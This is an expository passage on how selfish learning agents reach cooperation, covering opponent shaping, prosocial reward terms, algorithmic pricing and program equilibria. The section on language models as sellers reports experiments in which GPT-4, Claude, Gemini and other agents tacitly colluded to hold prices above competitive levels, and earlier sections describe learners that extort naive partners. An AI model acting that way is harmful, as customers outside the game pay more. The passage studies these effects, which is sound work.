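When two learners both prefer to cooperate, each occasionally explores defection, gets the high payoff of a lone defector, and raises its estimate of defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the estimate for cooperating, both switch to defection together. They now defect most of the time, so they quickly learn that mutual defection has a low payoff. They rarely try cooperation, so its estimate stays near its earlier high value, and soon both switch back. In effect, each learner compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, although neither can actually choose between those outcomes. At an exploration rate of 0.01, the paper's formula implies that cooperation is the preferred action more than 99% of the time.

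With more exploration, the learners would try cooperation often enough against a defecting partner to learn how little reward it brings, and the effect would disappear. Geng and colleagues call the state a "pseudo-equilibrium" and attribute it to too little exploration and biased estimates. The learners have no prosocial term and nobody told them to cooperate, so in a sense their cooperation did emerge. But it depends on both learners misjudging their own interests, and a single better-informed learner could exploit the other. Cooperation between selfish learners is therefore weak evidence about the game's structure until someone has checked that they explored enough.

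### Steering another learner

A *naive learner* simply follows its rewards, so anyone who controls those rewards can steer what it learns. Researchers call doing this deliberately *opponent shaping*.

Suppose Row cooperates with probability p after Column cooperates and with probability q after Column defects. Cooperating lowers Column's payoff by 1 now, but it raises the chance that Row cooperates next by p − q, which adds 2(p − q) to Column's expected payoff. Ignoring discounting, a naive Column learns to cooperate whenever p − q is above 1/2. Row does best by cooperating as little as possible while keeping Column cooperating, so it sets q to 0 and p just above 1/2. Column then always cooperates and averages little more than 1, while Row averages almost 2.5. This is extortion, the forced unequal split that Press and Dyson found, and Column's own learning leads it there.

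In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an early shaping method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Let V be Row's expected payoff, and let θ and φ be the numbers that define Row's and Column's strategies. A naive Row changes θ to raise V(θ, φ), while a LOLA Row changes it to raise V(θ, φ + Δφ), where Δφ is the step Column is about to take to raise its own payoff. Because Δφ depends on θ, the LOLA Row accounts for how its strategy affects what Column learns. Two LOLA learners reached cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

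LOLA requires information about the opponent, including its strategy, its payoffs and how it learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a successor, M-FOS (Lu and colleagues, 2022), that doesn't need an explicit model of the opponent. M-FOS treats the opponent's whole course of learning as part of the environment, and learns from experience which changes in its own strategy increase its payoff over many games.

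The LOLA calculation includes Column's payoffs, inside Δφ, but only to predict what Column will do. Changing them changes Row's prediction but not the value Row places on each outcome, so Row's objective has no prosocial term.

This is harder to see in a later method, Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than what the agent expected on average. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for two players replaces Row's advantage at time t with

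A(Row, t) + βδ × [Row's discounted past advantages] × A(Column, t)

where β sets the strength of the second part. Row now favours actions that are good for Column, so the formula looks very much like a prosocial term. But the bracket can be negative. If things have gone well for Row, it leans towards actions that help Column, and if they have gone badly, towards actions that hurt Column. Juan Duque and colleagues derived the formula from Row's attempt to influence Column for its own benefit. It is instrumental reciprocity in Sobel's sense, written into the update. The test for a prosocial term therefore has to look at the objective, since an update rule can contain other agents' payoffs for purely selfish reasons.

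### Why do two extortioners cooperate?

Shaping explains why a clever learner exploits a naive one, but it is less obvious why two clever learners should cooperate, as the LOLA agents did. Meulemans and colleagues call this finding surprising and not yet well understood, and set out to explain it.

They distinguish naive agents, which see only the current game and update after each batch of games, from "meta" agents, which see a long series of games and can therefore watch their partners learn. When their training method credits a meta agent's move, it also counts what the agent earns in later games, after the partner has updated. They found that M-FOS gave too much weight to the current game relative to these later earnings.

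*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the explanation for how selfish agents learn to cooperate. The best strategy against a naive learner is extortion, so an agent that meets naive learners learns to extort. When two extortioners meet, each pushes the other towards cooperating by making cooperation the more profitable response. Two extortioners with fixed strategies get stuck at mutual defection if each demands twice the other's surplus, but these agents keep learning, and each can raise its own payoff by giving way. On this account, agents must meet naive learners to learn extortion, and then other extortioners to move from extortion to cooperation.

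Weis and colleagues then asked whether agents could reach cooperation without a built-in split between naive and aware learners. Their game is the running game with 1 subtracted from every payoff, repeated for 100 rounds. The agents are *sequence models*, networks that choose each move based on the whole history of the game. Each agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consists of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody tells the agent which kind of partner it faces.

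With this training, agents learned to cooperate with each other under two learning methods. The first, a standard method, adjusts the agent's strategy directly. The second trains a model to predict the whole course of the game, including the agent's own moves, and favours moves that it predicts will lead to high reward.

Weis and colleagues tested the proposed causes one at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out what kind of partner it had and to adapt within a single game, without any change to its network. This ability is called *in-context learning*.
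2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its partner can be led into unfair cooperation.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then over the course of training.

Agents also ended in mutual defection in two further experiments, each of which removed part of the design. In one, the researchers told each agent at the start which partner it faced and gave it the exact numbers that defined any fixed strategy. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so agents trained only against another learner. An agent that knows its partner in advance doesn't need to adapt during the game, so its partner has no adaptation to shape. The first result is good evidence for the proposed chain of causes, since we would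 normally expect more information to help.

With the standard learning method, pairs of extortioners in the third step moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back to defection, depending on the random starting point. The fixed length is also a slight problem, because by backward induction, selfish players should defect throughout a game that always ends after round 100. Weis and colleagues argue that for networks this small, 100 rounds is close enough to an endless game. A more capable agent might learn to count the rounds, and it isn't clear that cooperation would then continue.

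### Is the choice of partners a specification?

The agents in this experiment are rewarded only with the game's payoffs, with no added prosocial term. But the researchers chose the training partners, and without those partners the agents defected. Someone could reasonably say that the researchers specified cooperation indirectly, through their choice of partners.

The fixed strategies are random and, on average, as likely to cooperate as to defect. In Axelrod's second tournament, by contrast, many entrants wrote programs that they expected to cooperate with tit for tat. The training teaches agents to adapt to their partners, not simply to be nice, since the same skills also produced extortion when the partner was frozen. Cooperation follows only when both sides adapt.

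However, Weis and colleagues chose a mixed pool because earlier work had suggested that variety leads to cooperation. They resemble the planner who introduces a fine for defecting, whose values appear in no agent's objective. They seem to have specified the conditions for cooperation without specifying cooperation itself. How much credit the structure deserves depends on how wide a range of pools would work. If many different pools did, cooperation would look like a natural result of dealing with varied partners, but it would be mostly due to the choice of pool if only a narrow range did. A pool containing only players who always defect would presumably fail, because the agents would have nothing to adapt to.

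In a newer shaping method, designers did put a value into the training. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to act as a learning rule that determines how an agent changes its strategy after each match. An agent using the finished rule has access to its own payoffs and what happened in its matches, but not to its opponent's payoffs or strategy. Lee and colleagues asked whether shaping emerges from such a rule without being specified, and they found behaviour consistent with shaping. In a tournament across several games, the rule had the highest average score, both overall and against itself.

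They trained the first version of the rule on a fixed mix of partners: 40% copies of itself, 40% naive learners, 10% players who almost always cooperate and 10% who almost always defect. In games between copies, each agent received the average of their two scores. This shared reward made cooperation the goal, so the rule's cooperation with itself is poor evidence of emergence. Its success against naive learners may still show that agents can learn shaping through selfish training.

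### Agents with a prosocial term

Many designers add a prosocial term and avoid the problem of finding the right partners. The agents still learn by trial and error, but now from their own reward plus a social term. The three terms that Mohamed and colleagues study are easiest to compare as formulas. Let x be an agent's own recent rewards and y the average of the others':

- **Benevolence:** αy
- **A fixed ratio:** α(x cos φ + y sin φ), where the angle φ sets how much the others count
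- **Inequity aversion:** minus α times the average amount by which others are ahead, minus β times the average amount by which they are behind

Enough benevolence makes cooperation the better move whatever the other player does, but inequity aversion can make it better only when the other player also cooperates. In the running game, an inequity-averse player who defects alone values its payoff of 3 at 3 − 3β, because it is 3 ahead of its partner. If β is above 1/3, this is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, because it involves no inequality and a player who cooperates alone gets 0 − 3α. Learners that start out defecting can therefore keep defecting even though they all dislike inequality.

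This may be why inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on the running game with 3 subtracted from every payoff. Agents that learned to give each other incentives did cooperate, but they failed to when the researchers rescaled the payoffs, even though the dilemma was the same.

Their own method, DRIVE, has agents exchange the differences between their rewards. In the simplest case, where the exploited player's average so far equals its latest payoff, the exchange swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and a cooperator, so the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 3. The payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection don't change. Cooperating is then the better move whatever the other player does, even if all the payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. DRIVE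 fails the test, even though the agents start out selfish, because the reward each agent learns from now depends on the other's payoffs.

Mohamed and colleagues compared social terms in three more complicated games. Besides Escape Room and Clean Up, they used Commons Harvest, in which seven agents eat apples that grow back only near other apples. An agent that eats the last apples in a patch destroys it for everyone. Agents can also fire a beam, at a cost of 1 to the shooter and 50 to the target. The table gives the total reward of the whole group, averaged over eight runs:

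| Learners | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social term | −0.3 | 248 | 211 |
| Benevolent, seeing others' rewards | 17 | 1,530 | 657 |
| Benevolent, estimating them | 15.7 | 1,286 | 416 |
| Inequity-averse, seeing others' rewards | 17 | 964 | −1,935 |
| Inequity-averse, estimating them | 17 | 1,353 | 271 |

The benevolent agents use their estimates to adjust how strongly each action counts in learning, while the inequity-averse agents add theirs to the reward, together with a forecast of what the other agents are about to earn.

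Benevolent agents did far better than selfish ones in all three games, as one would expect if the selfish agents could cooperate but had no reason to. This is clearest in Escape Room, where within a single episode pulling the lever helps only others. In principle the agents could take turns across episodes, but their strategies had no memory of earlier episodes, so repetition couldn't help.

Aversion to inequality sometimes made things worse. In Commons Harvest, agents that could see they were behind had a reason to fire their beam at those ahead, and some groups spent their time shooting one another. The average total was −1,935, and although totals varied enormously between runs, only the beam can make one negative. In Clean Up, an agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that is cleaning the river, although more apples will soon grow for the cleaner. When the penalty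 for being ahead was strong, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating. Agents that also forecast the others' future rewards avoided this, and the poorest of them collected about 252 apples, compared with 96 for the poorest agent in the group that only saw true rewards.

A prosocial term also doesn't determine who bears the burden of cooperation. In Escape Room, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a record of who had been ahead in the past, the agents shared the job. But the group earned only about a quarter of the best possible score, because the agents had no signal for whose turn it was.

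In one control group in Commons Harvest, agents had no information about anyone else and only a rescaled version of their own reward. They collected 302, compared with 211 for ordinary selfish learners, and had the highest Nash welfare of any group in that game. They also left their apples for longer before eating them. So at least some of the restraint in this game can come from how a selfish agent learns, and a higher score for agents with a social term doesn't by itself prove that concern for others caused it.

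The researchers' values also affected their choice of settings. They tried 108 combinations in Clean Up with five agents, and chose the best once by total reward and once by Nash welfare. The best combination by total reward used agents that could see the others' true rewards, while the best by Nash welfare used inequity-averse agents that estimated them.

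## Who gains when pricing algorithms learn to cooperate?

Cooperation between selfish learners can harm people outside the game. Two shops that sell similar goods face a social dilemma, because each can win customers by undercutting the other, yet both earn more if both keep their prices high. Economists call it *collusion* when sellers keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts, and *tacit* collusion when the sellers do this without any agreement or communication. In both cases the sellers are cooperating, and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

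### The pricing game

The best-known demonstration that learning algorithms can reach tacit collusion by themselves comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their main experiment, two firms each sell one product, which costs 1 per unit to make, and set their prices at the same moment in every round. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the share of potential customers who buy from firm 1 is

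e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end stands for buying nothing. A firm's payoff is its share of customers times its profit on each sale.

If the firms play only once, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.47, and each firm earns 0.223. Their joint profit is highest at 1.93, the price a monopolist would charge for both products, and each then earns 0.338. A simpler version by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, allows only these two prices, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma:

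| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 1.93** | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Firm charges 1.47** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

The payoffs have the same order as in the running game, but a short punishment is more effective here. Undercutting raises a firm's payoff by only 0.030 for one round, while a single round of low prices on both sides lowers it by 0.115. With very little exploration, win-stay, lose-shift is therefore stable when δ is above roughly a quarter, whereas it is never stable in the running game.

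### What the algorithms learned

Each firm's program in the main experiment was a Q-learner that chose among 15 prices, from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.93, and remembered both firms' last prices. It kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each of the 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of last prices. After every round it revised one of these 3,375 estimates:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

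The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest round gets, and the discount factor δ was 0.95. The programs began by choosing prices at random and explored less over time. They knew nothing about the market and could not communicate. Each program's only reward was its own profit, so its objective contained no prosocial term.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0%, the profit at the competitive price, to 100%, the profit at the monopoly price. Across a wide range of settings, pairs of programs ended up between 70% and 90%. In the settings the researchers studied most closely, the average was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (Schildknecht, 2026) replicated the study by translating the original code from Fortran into Python, and again found profits between 70% and 90% on this scale.

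High prices might only mean that the programs had learned badly, like the Q-learners that cooperate by mistake because they explore too little. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested cases where punishment can't work. Programs with no memory of past prices earned little more than competitive profits. So did programs that gave little weight to the future, with a profit gain of only 16% at a discount factor (δ) of 0.35.

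They also tested for punishment directly by forcing one program in a trained pair to cut its price for a single round, then letting both continue as they had learned. When the pair had settled on 1.78, the most common price, the other program responded by lowering its own price by about 13%, to about 1.54. The program that had cut its price also charged a low price in the next round, although its rival's last price had been high, so it had apparently learned to expect the punishment. Prices then climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price ended up worse off, typically losing 3% to 4% of its discounted profit. Schildknecht's programs went through the same kind of price war before returning to high prices.

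Calvano and colleagues never saw grim trigger, which can't survive the exploratory price cuts that Q-learners keep making.

The programs hadn't learned to be cooperative in general. When the researchers paired programs that had learned with different partners, the average gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered only as the new partners adapted to each other.

### Would a firm choose such an algorithm?

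At typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle. Den Boer and colleagues argue that this is far too long to matter. With a δ of 0.95, profits after round 165 make up less than 0.1% of the total each program is supposed to maximize. In the first 165 rounds, the programs choose almost every price at random. They still earn more than competitive firms, but only because most of the prices on the menu are above 1.47. On a menu with 1.47 in the middle, they would earn 22% less than competitive firms by pricing at random.

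This objection depends partly on taking δ literally. If prices change every hour, a firm with a δ of 0.95 practically ignores any profit more than a week away, and real firms are far more patient than that. But den Boer and colleagues also tried more realistic values of δ, close to 1, in the two-price game, and the share of pairs that reached a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero.

They also object that both firms have to use the same algorithm. To see what happens otherwise, they let Q-learning compete with Exp3, a standard algorithm that ignores the rival's last price and picks each price with a probability that rises with its estimated profit. The table gives a firm's total discounted profit at a δ of 0.9999, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level:

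| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses Q-learning** | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| **Firm uses Exp3** | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more with Exp3 whatever its rival uses, but both firms earn more if both use Q-learning than if both use Exp3. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* notes that the two Q-learners also start at the same time, with the same settings and the same menu of prices, and argues that this much synchronization suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. If so, the firms would have specified the cooperation themselves by agreeing on the software.

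Other algorithms learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, a neural-network method that applies what it learns about one price to similar prices and maximizes average profit without discounting the future. In the same two-firm market, it could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, which is still about six years at one price an hour. The gains were also smaller, about 30% on average, less than the firms would have earned by choosing prices at random from the same range.

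Some evidence comes from real markets. In a study of German petrol stations cited by Frick, Assad, Clark and colleagues found that profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. The rise took a couple of years. Nobody could observe what the algorithms had learned, but the pattern is what one would expect if they had to learn to collude with each other.

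### Does punishment hold the prices up?

When firms keep prices high because undercutting would be punished, the high price results from the repeated game, as cooperation does under grim trigger. But firms may also charge a high price only because they have never learned that undercutting is profitable.

Den Boer and colleagues argue that the forced price cut doesn't show which of these is happening. If firm 1 undercuts, both firms charge the low price for one round, and both then return to the high price, it looks like punishment. But in the example they construct, firm 1 never reacts when firm 2 undercuts, so firm 2 could undercut in every round without retaliation and fails to do so. In their simulations of the two-price game, both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, but only about 43% of pairs ended in a collusive equilibrium.

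Calvano and colleagues had also calculated each program's best possible reply to its rival's final strategy, which partly answers this. In about half of the sessions both programs were already playing best replies, and the average gain in those sessions was still 85%. At such high prices a firm can always earn more for one round by undercutting, so if undercutting isn't its best reply, the rival's reaction must deter it. Those sessions are therefore good evidence of real punishment. In the others the programs usually came close to a best reply, which is weaker evidence.

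Frick's results are similarly mixed. In 36% of tests, a one-round price cut did not increase profit. In the rest, it usually increased profit by only hundredths of a percent, but the figure is small partly because Frick's measure spreads the gain from one round over 100 rounds. In the runs where punishment worked, it lasted one round, and prices then rose gradually.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that prices can also stay high simply because firms haven't learned what undercutting would earn. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and, by luck, every firm charges the same high price in every round of exploration. The estimate for that price grows, while the estimates for undercutting stay at zero. When exploration stops, the firms keep charging the high price forever, without any need for punishment. Firms can get stuck at the competitive price in the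 same way, so this mechanism does not favour cooperation.

The proof doesn't show how often this happens. It counts only one lucky path, so the minimum probability it guarantees is at most 1 in 50,625 for two firms with 15 prices. Ignorance is also unlikely to explain the 85% gains, because random exploration alone had the algorithms try each price about 20 times in each situation. Chica and colleagues note that after long exploration, high prices depend on what the firms have learned about punishment. Ignorance explains high prices better when exploration is short. In a study that Chica and colleagues cite, algorithms that also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged ended up competing.

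### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices much faster, because they don't have to learn from scratch. In 2024 Fish and colleagues put agents running GPT-4 in the two-firm market and told them to maximize long-run profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the results. The agents charged more than the competitive price without any instruction to collude, and small changes in the prompt's wording greatly affected how much more. They tended to follow a rival's price increases and cuts with their own. When the researchers planted reasoning about undercutting in the agents' notes, prices came down.

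A newer experiment mixes models from different companies, which bears directly on the objection that rivals must use the same algorithm. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers for 200 rounds each. Every seller was a cheap model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with its reasoning set to the minimum. The prompt set the goal of maximizing cumulative profit and did not mention undercutting, coordination or rivals' strategies. Each seller saw the last 20 rounds of prices and could leave itself a short note.

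When all four sellers used the same model, profits varied widely by model. On a scale where 0% is competitive profit and 100% is monopoly profit, Claude markets reached 79%, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets earned no more than competitive profit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove too many customers away. Mixing the models made no significant difference on average, although markets with one seller of each kind were less collusive than the average single-model market. Agents from different vendors can therefore keep prices high without the synchronization that den Boer and colleagues found implausible for Q-learners.

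The sellers shared the gains unequally. Gemini opened with the highest price and earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and won more customers. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. That is weak punishment, and with four firms the incentive to undercut is large. If one seller drops to 1.50 while the other three stay at the monopoly price of 2.05, its profit for that round rises by about 70%, from 0.20 to 0.34, and each of the others earns only 0.08.

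These results make it harder to attribute the collusion to the structure of the game. All the sellers faced the same market with the same instruction, yet some models colluded almost fully and others didn't collude at all. The difference must come from the models, which had already learned from human writing. Nobody told them to collude, but they may have picked up the idea from that writing that price wars are bad for business.

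Instructions can also lower prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid tacit collusion brought prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, barely above cost. These prices are below the one-round Nash equilibrium, so the instruction did more than restore ordinary competition. It made the agents give up profit that each could have earned by raising its own price. Such an instruction may not work everywhere. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which models chose quantities instead of prices. In that experiment, a prohibition in the prompt failed to reduce collusion, but outside enforcement succeeded.

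### The customers are not players

Customers enter the pricing game only through the formula for demand, with no moves or payoffs of their own. If going without the product caused them ten times as much hardship but demand stayed the same, the firms' payoffs would not change, and neither would what the algorithms learn.

For this kind of demand, economists measure what customers gain beyond what they pay, in money terms, as 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the formula above. When both firms raise their prices from 1.47 to 1.78, customers lose about 0.27 by this measure, which is more than the two firms' combined gain of about 0.20. The share of potential customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 17%. The higher price is therefore a Pareto improvement only if we leave out the customers.

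The repeated game can explain why the firms cooperate, but not whether the customers should count. The same is true of the two soldiers with their mortars, whose cooperation helps them both and harms the enemy. Someone has to decide whose payoffs matter before calling cooperation good, and any formula that combines people's utilities requires the same decision.

Competition law largely protects customers, so it treats mutual defection by sellers as the desirable outcome, but it mostly targets agreements. Chica and colleagues explain that high prices count as collusion under US law only if there was an agreement, so algorithms that never communicate are generally legal. In one case that reached court, poster sellers on Amazon had agreed on prices and then written code to carry out the agreement. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could test suspect algorithms in simulated markets,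 which they can't do with human managers. Testing only for punishment would miss firms that have never learned to undercut, even though their customers pay just as much.

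## Can agents cooperate in a single encounter by reading or predicting each other?

A regulator with a copy of a pricing algorithm can find out how it will respond to a price cut before any sale, and a rival with a copy could do the same. This makes cooperation possible in a single round. Under grim trigger, Column's move depends on what Row did in earlier rounds, but if Column can read Row's program or predict Row well enough, Column's move can depend on what Row is about to do.

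### Programs that recognize themselves

In a *program game*, Row and Column submit computer programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's source code as input, and the two then play one round of the running game. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player gains by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. (A standard trick called quining lets a program refer to its own full text without being infinitely long.) If Column submits CliqueBot, Row has two kinds of option:

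- Submit CliqueBot too. Both programs cooperate and Row gets 2.
- Submit anything else. Column's program defects, so Row gets 1 if its own program defects and 0 if it cooperates.

Row does best with CliqueBot, and so does Column by the same reasoning, so two CliqueBots are an equilibrium in which both cooperate.

Defecting is still the dominant move in the underlying game, but dominance assumes that Column's move stays fixed when Row's changes. Here it doesn't, because a program that defects against CliqueBot has a different text from CliqueBot's, and Column's program responds to the text. Neither player needs a prosocial term in its objective for this to work, and CliqueBot doesn't refer to payoffs.

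But the equilibrium is very fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the programs will defect if a comment is added to one of them, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Giving CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents helps a little, but somebody has to decide in advance who belongs on it. Den Boer and colleagues had a similar objection to collusion between identical Q-learners. Two players who submit identical text have presumably talked beforehand, and their cooperation then owes a lot to that conversation.

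### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, no matter how the opponent is written. The obvious method is to run the opponent's program and copy its move, but if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither program finishes.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this by using proofs. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use *Peano arithmetic*, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so it is possible to state in arithmetic that a certain program cooperates or that a certain statement has a proof.

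It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The answer comes from *Löb's theorem*:

> If the axioms prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", then they prove S itself.

Consistent axioms of this kind can't prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for every S, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths. Let S be the false statement 0 = 1. Proving "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" would amount to proving that the axioms never lead to a contradiction, and by Löb's theorem they would then prove 0 = 1. So consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

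Now let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first". The proof that they cooperate has five steps:

1. If A has a proof, then B is true, because the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate. Likewise, if B has a proof, then A is true.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, "A and B" is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each.
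4. So if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true. Arithmetic can prove this, since it follows from the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B". Both FairBots find the proof, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this result. Neither FairBot has to wait for the other to commit, because a single proof can cover both programs at once. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether two FairBots would cooperate, and all of them gave the wrong answer at first. It is easy to assume that each program waits for the other, so that both fail to find a proof and defect.

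The result depends on what the programs try to prove. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent will defect end up defecting against each other, although their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The argument in the five steps still works if we replace "cooperates" with "defects".

If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player facing FairBot can therefore get 2 by submitting a program that provably cooperates, and at most 1 otherwise, so two FairBots are an equilibrium. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms.

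FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste. Their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

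For the second condition, PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot only if there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and ruling out such a false proof requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent. Barasz and colleagues also prove that no program of this general type can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot unless it checks how its opponent treats a third program.

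PrudentBot defects against a harmless opponent, scoring 3 to the opponent's 0, so kindness can't explain why it cooperates with FairBot.

### Proofs of limited length

The FairBot in the five steps can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer can do. Critch studies a version that searches only proofs shorter than k characters. If k is too small for it to complete any proof, this version always defects. When k is large, it isn't obvious whether two such programs cooperate, because the proof they need is about what they can prove within the limit.

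Critch shows that they do, by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose the axioms prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the axioms also prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The resulting theorem about cooperation applies to any two programs, not only FairBot, that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Each program searches for proofs up to a length limit that grows with the length of the opponent's source code. If the limits are high enough and the proof system meets some technical conditions, the two programs cooperate. The theorem guarantees that a high enough limit exists, but not that the search is practical.

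If the opponent is a large neural network, another obstacle is that proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They return to running the opponent's program, which works even when nobody understands how it reaches its decisions.

### Running the other program

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld found a simple way to stop the endless chain of simulations. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, the chain eventually reaches a program that cooperates without simulating, and every program before it copies that move. At ε = 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average.

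Suppose Column submits this program and Row submits one that cooperates with probability q. Column then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and Row's average payoff is

1 − q + 2(ε + (1 − ε)q) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

When ε is below 1/2, Row's expected payoff rises with q, so Row does best by always cooperating. At ε = 0.1, Row gets 2 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. Row's program can't cooperate only in simulations, because it gets the same input there as in the real game.

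This is closely related to repeated play. The simulations act like earlier rounds of an imaginary game in which the program plays something like tit for tat. The chance 1 − ε of another simulation takes the place of the discount factor and must exceed 1/2, which is also the threshold for grim trigger.

Oesterheld's program has trouble with three or more players. If each program runs two others, the number of simulations can grow without end. Running one opponent chosen at random doesn't always help, as Cooper and colleagues show with a three-player game:

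- Players 2 and 3 each choose between giving everybody 3 and taking 8 for themselves.
- Player 1 can do nothing, or can move 3 units from player 2 to player 3 or the other way round.

If everybody cooperates, each player gets 6, but if player 2 alone defects, it gets 11. Both of the other players must act to deter it. If player 3 defects in response and player 1 takes 3 from player 2, player 2 gets 5. But if player 1 punishes player 3 by mistake, player 2 still gets 11. A program that has only seen player 2 defect in one simulation can't tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3.

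Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program compute which round of the imaginary game it is in. All the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, and each counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise it runs all the programs on shortened copies of the sequence, which puts them in earlier rounds, and then responds to the whole history of moves. The chain of simulations can't go deeper than the original count, so the programs stop with probability 1. In their basic form, however, they have infinite expected running time when ε is small, because the number of simulations grows exponentially with the count.

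With a shared random sequence, these programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without one, they can sustain fewer of these outcomes, and Cooper and colleagues prove that no program based on simulation can sustain them all. Private random numbers are enough for a similar result in games like the running one, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from each player's move.

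### Program games have bad equilibria too

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games. Much as in repeated games, players can sustain any payoffs they could reach by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random, as long as each gets at least its reservation value. Mutual defection gives each player exactly its reservation value, so two DefectBots are an equilibrium.

Very unequal outcomes are also possible. Suppose Row submits a program that cooperates 60% of the time, Column submits one that always cooperates, and each program defects unless the other's text is exactly what it expects. Row averages 2.4 and Column 1.2, the same division as in the five-round cycle that patient players can sustain. Column would get at most 1 by submitting a different program, so it accepts the unfair split.

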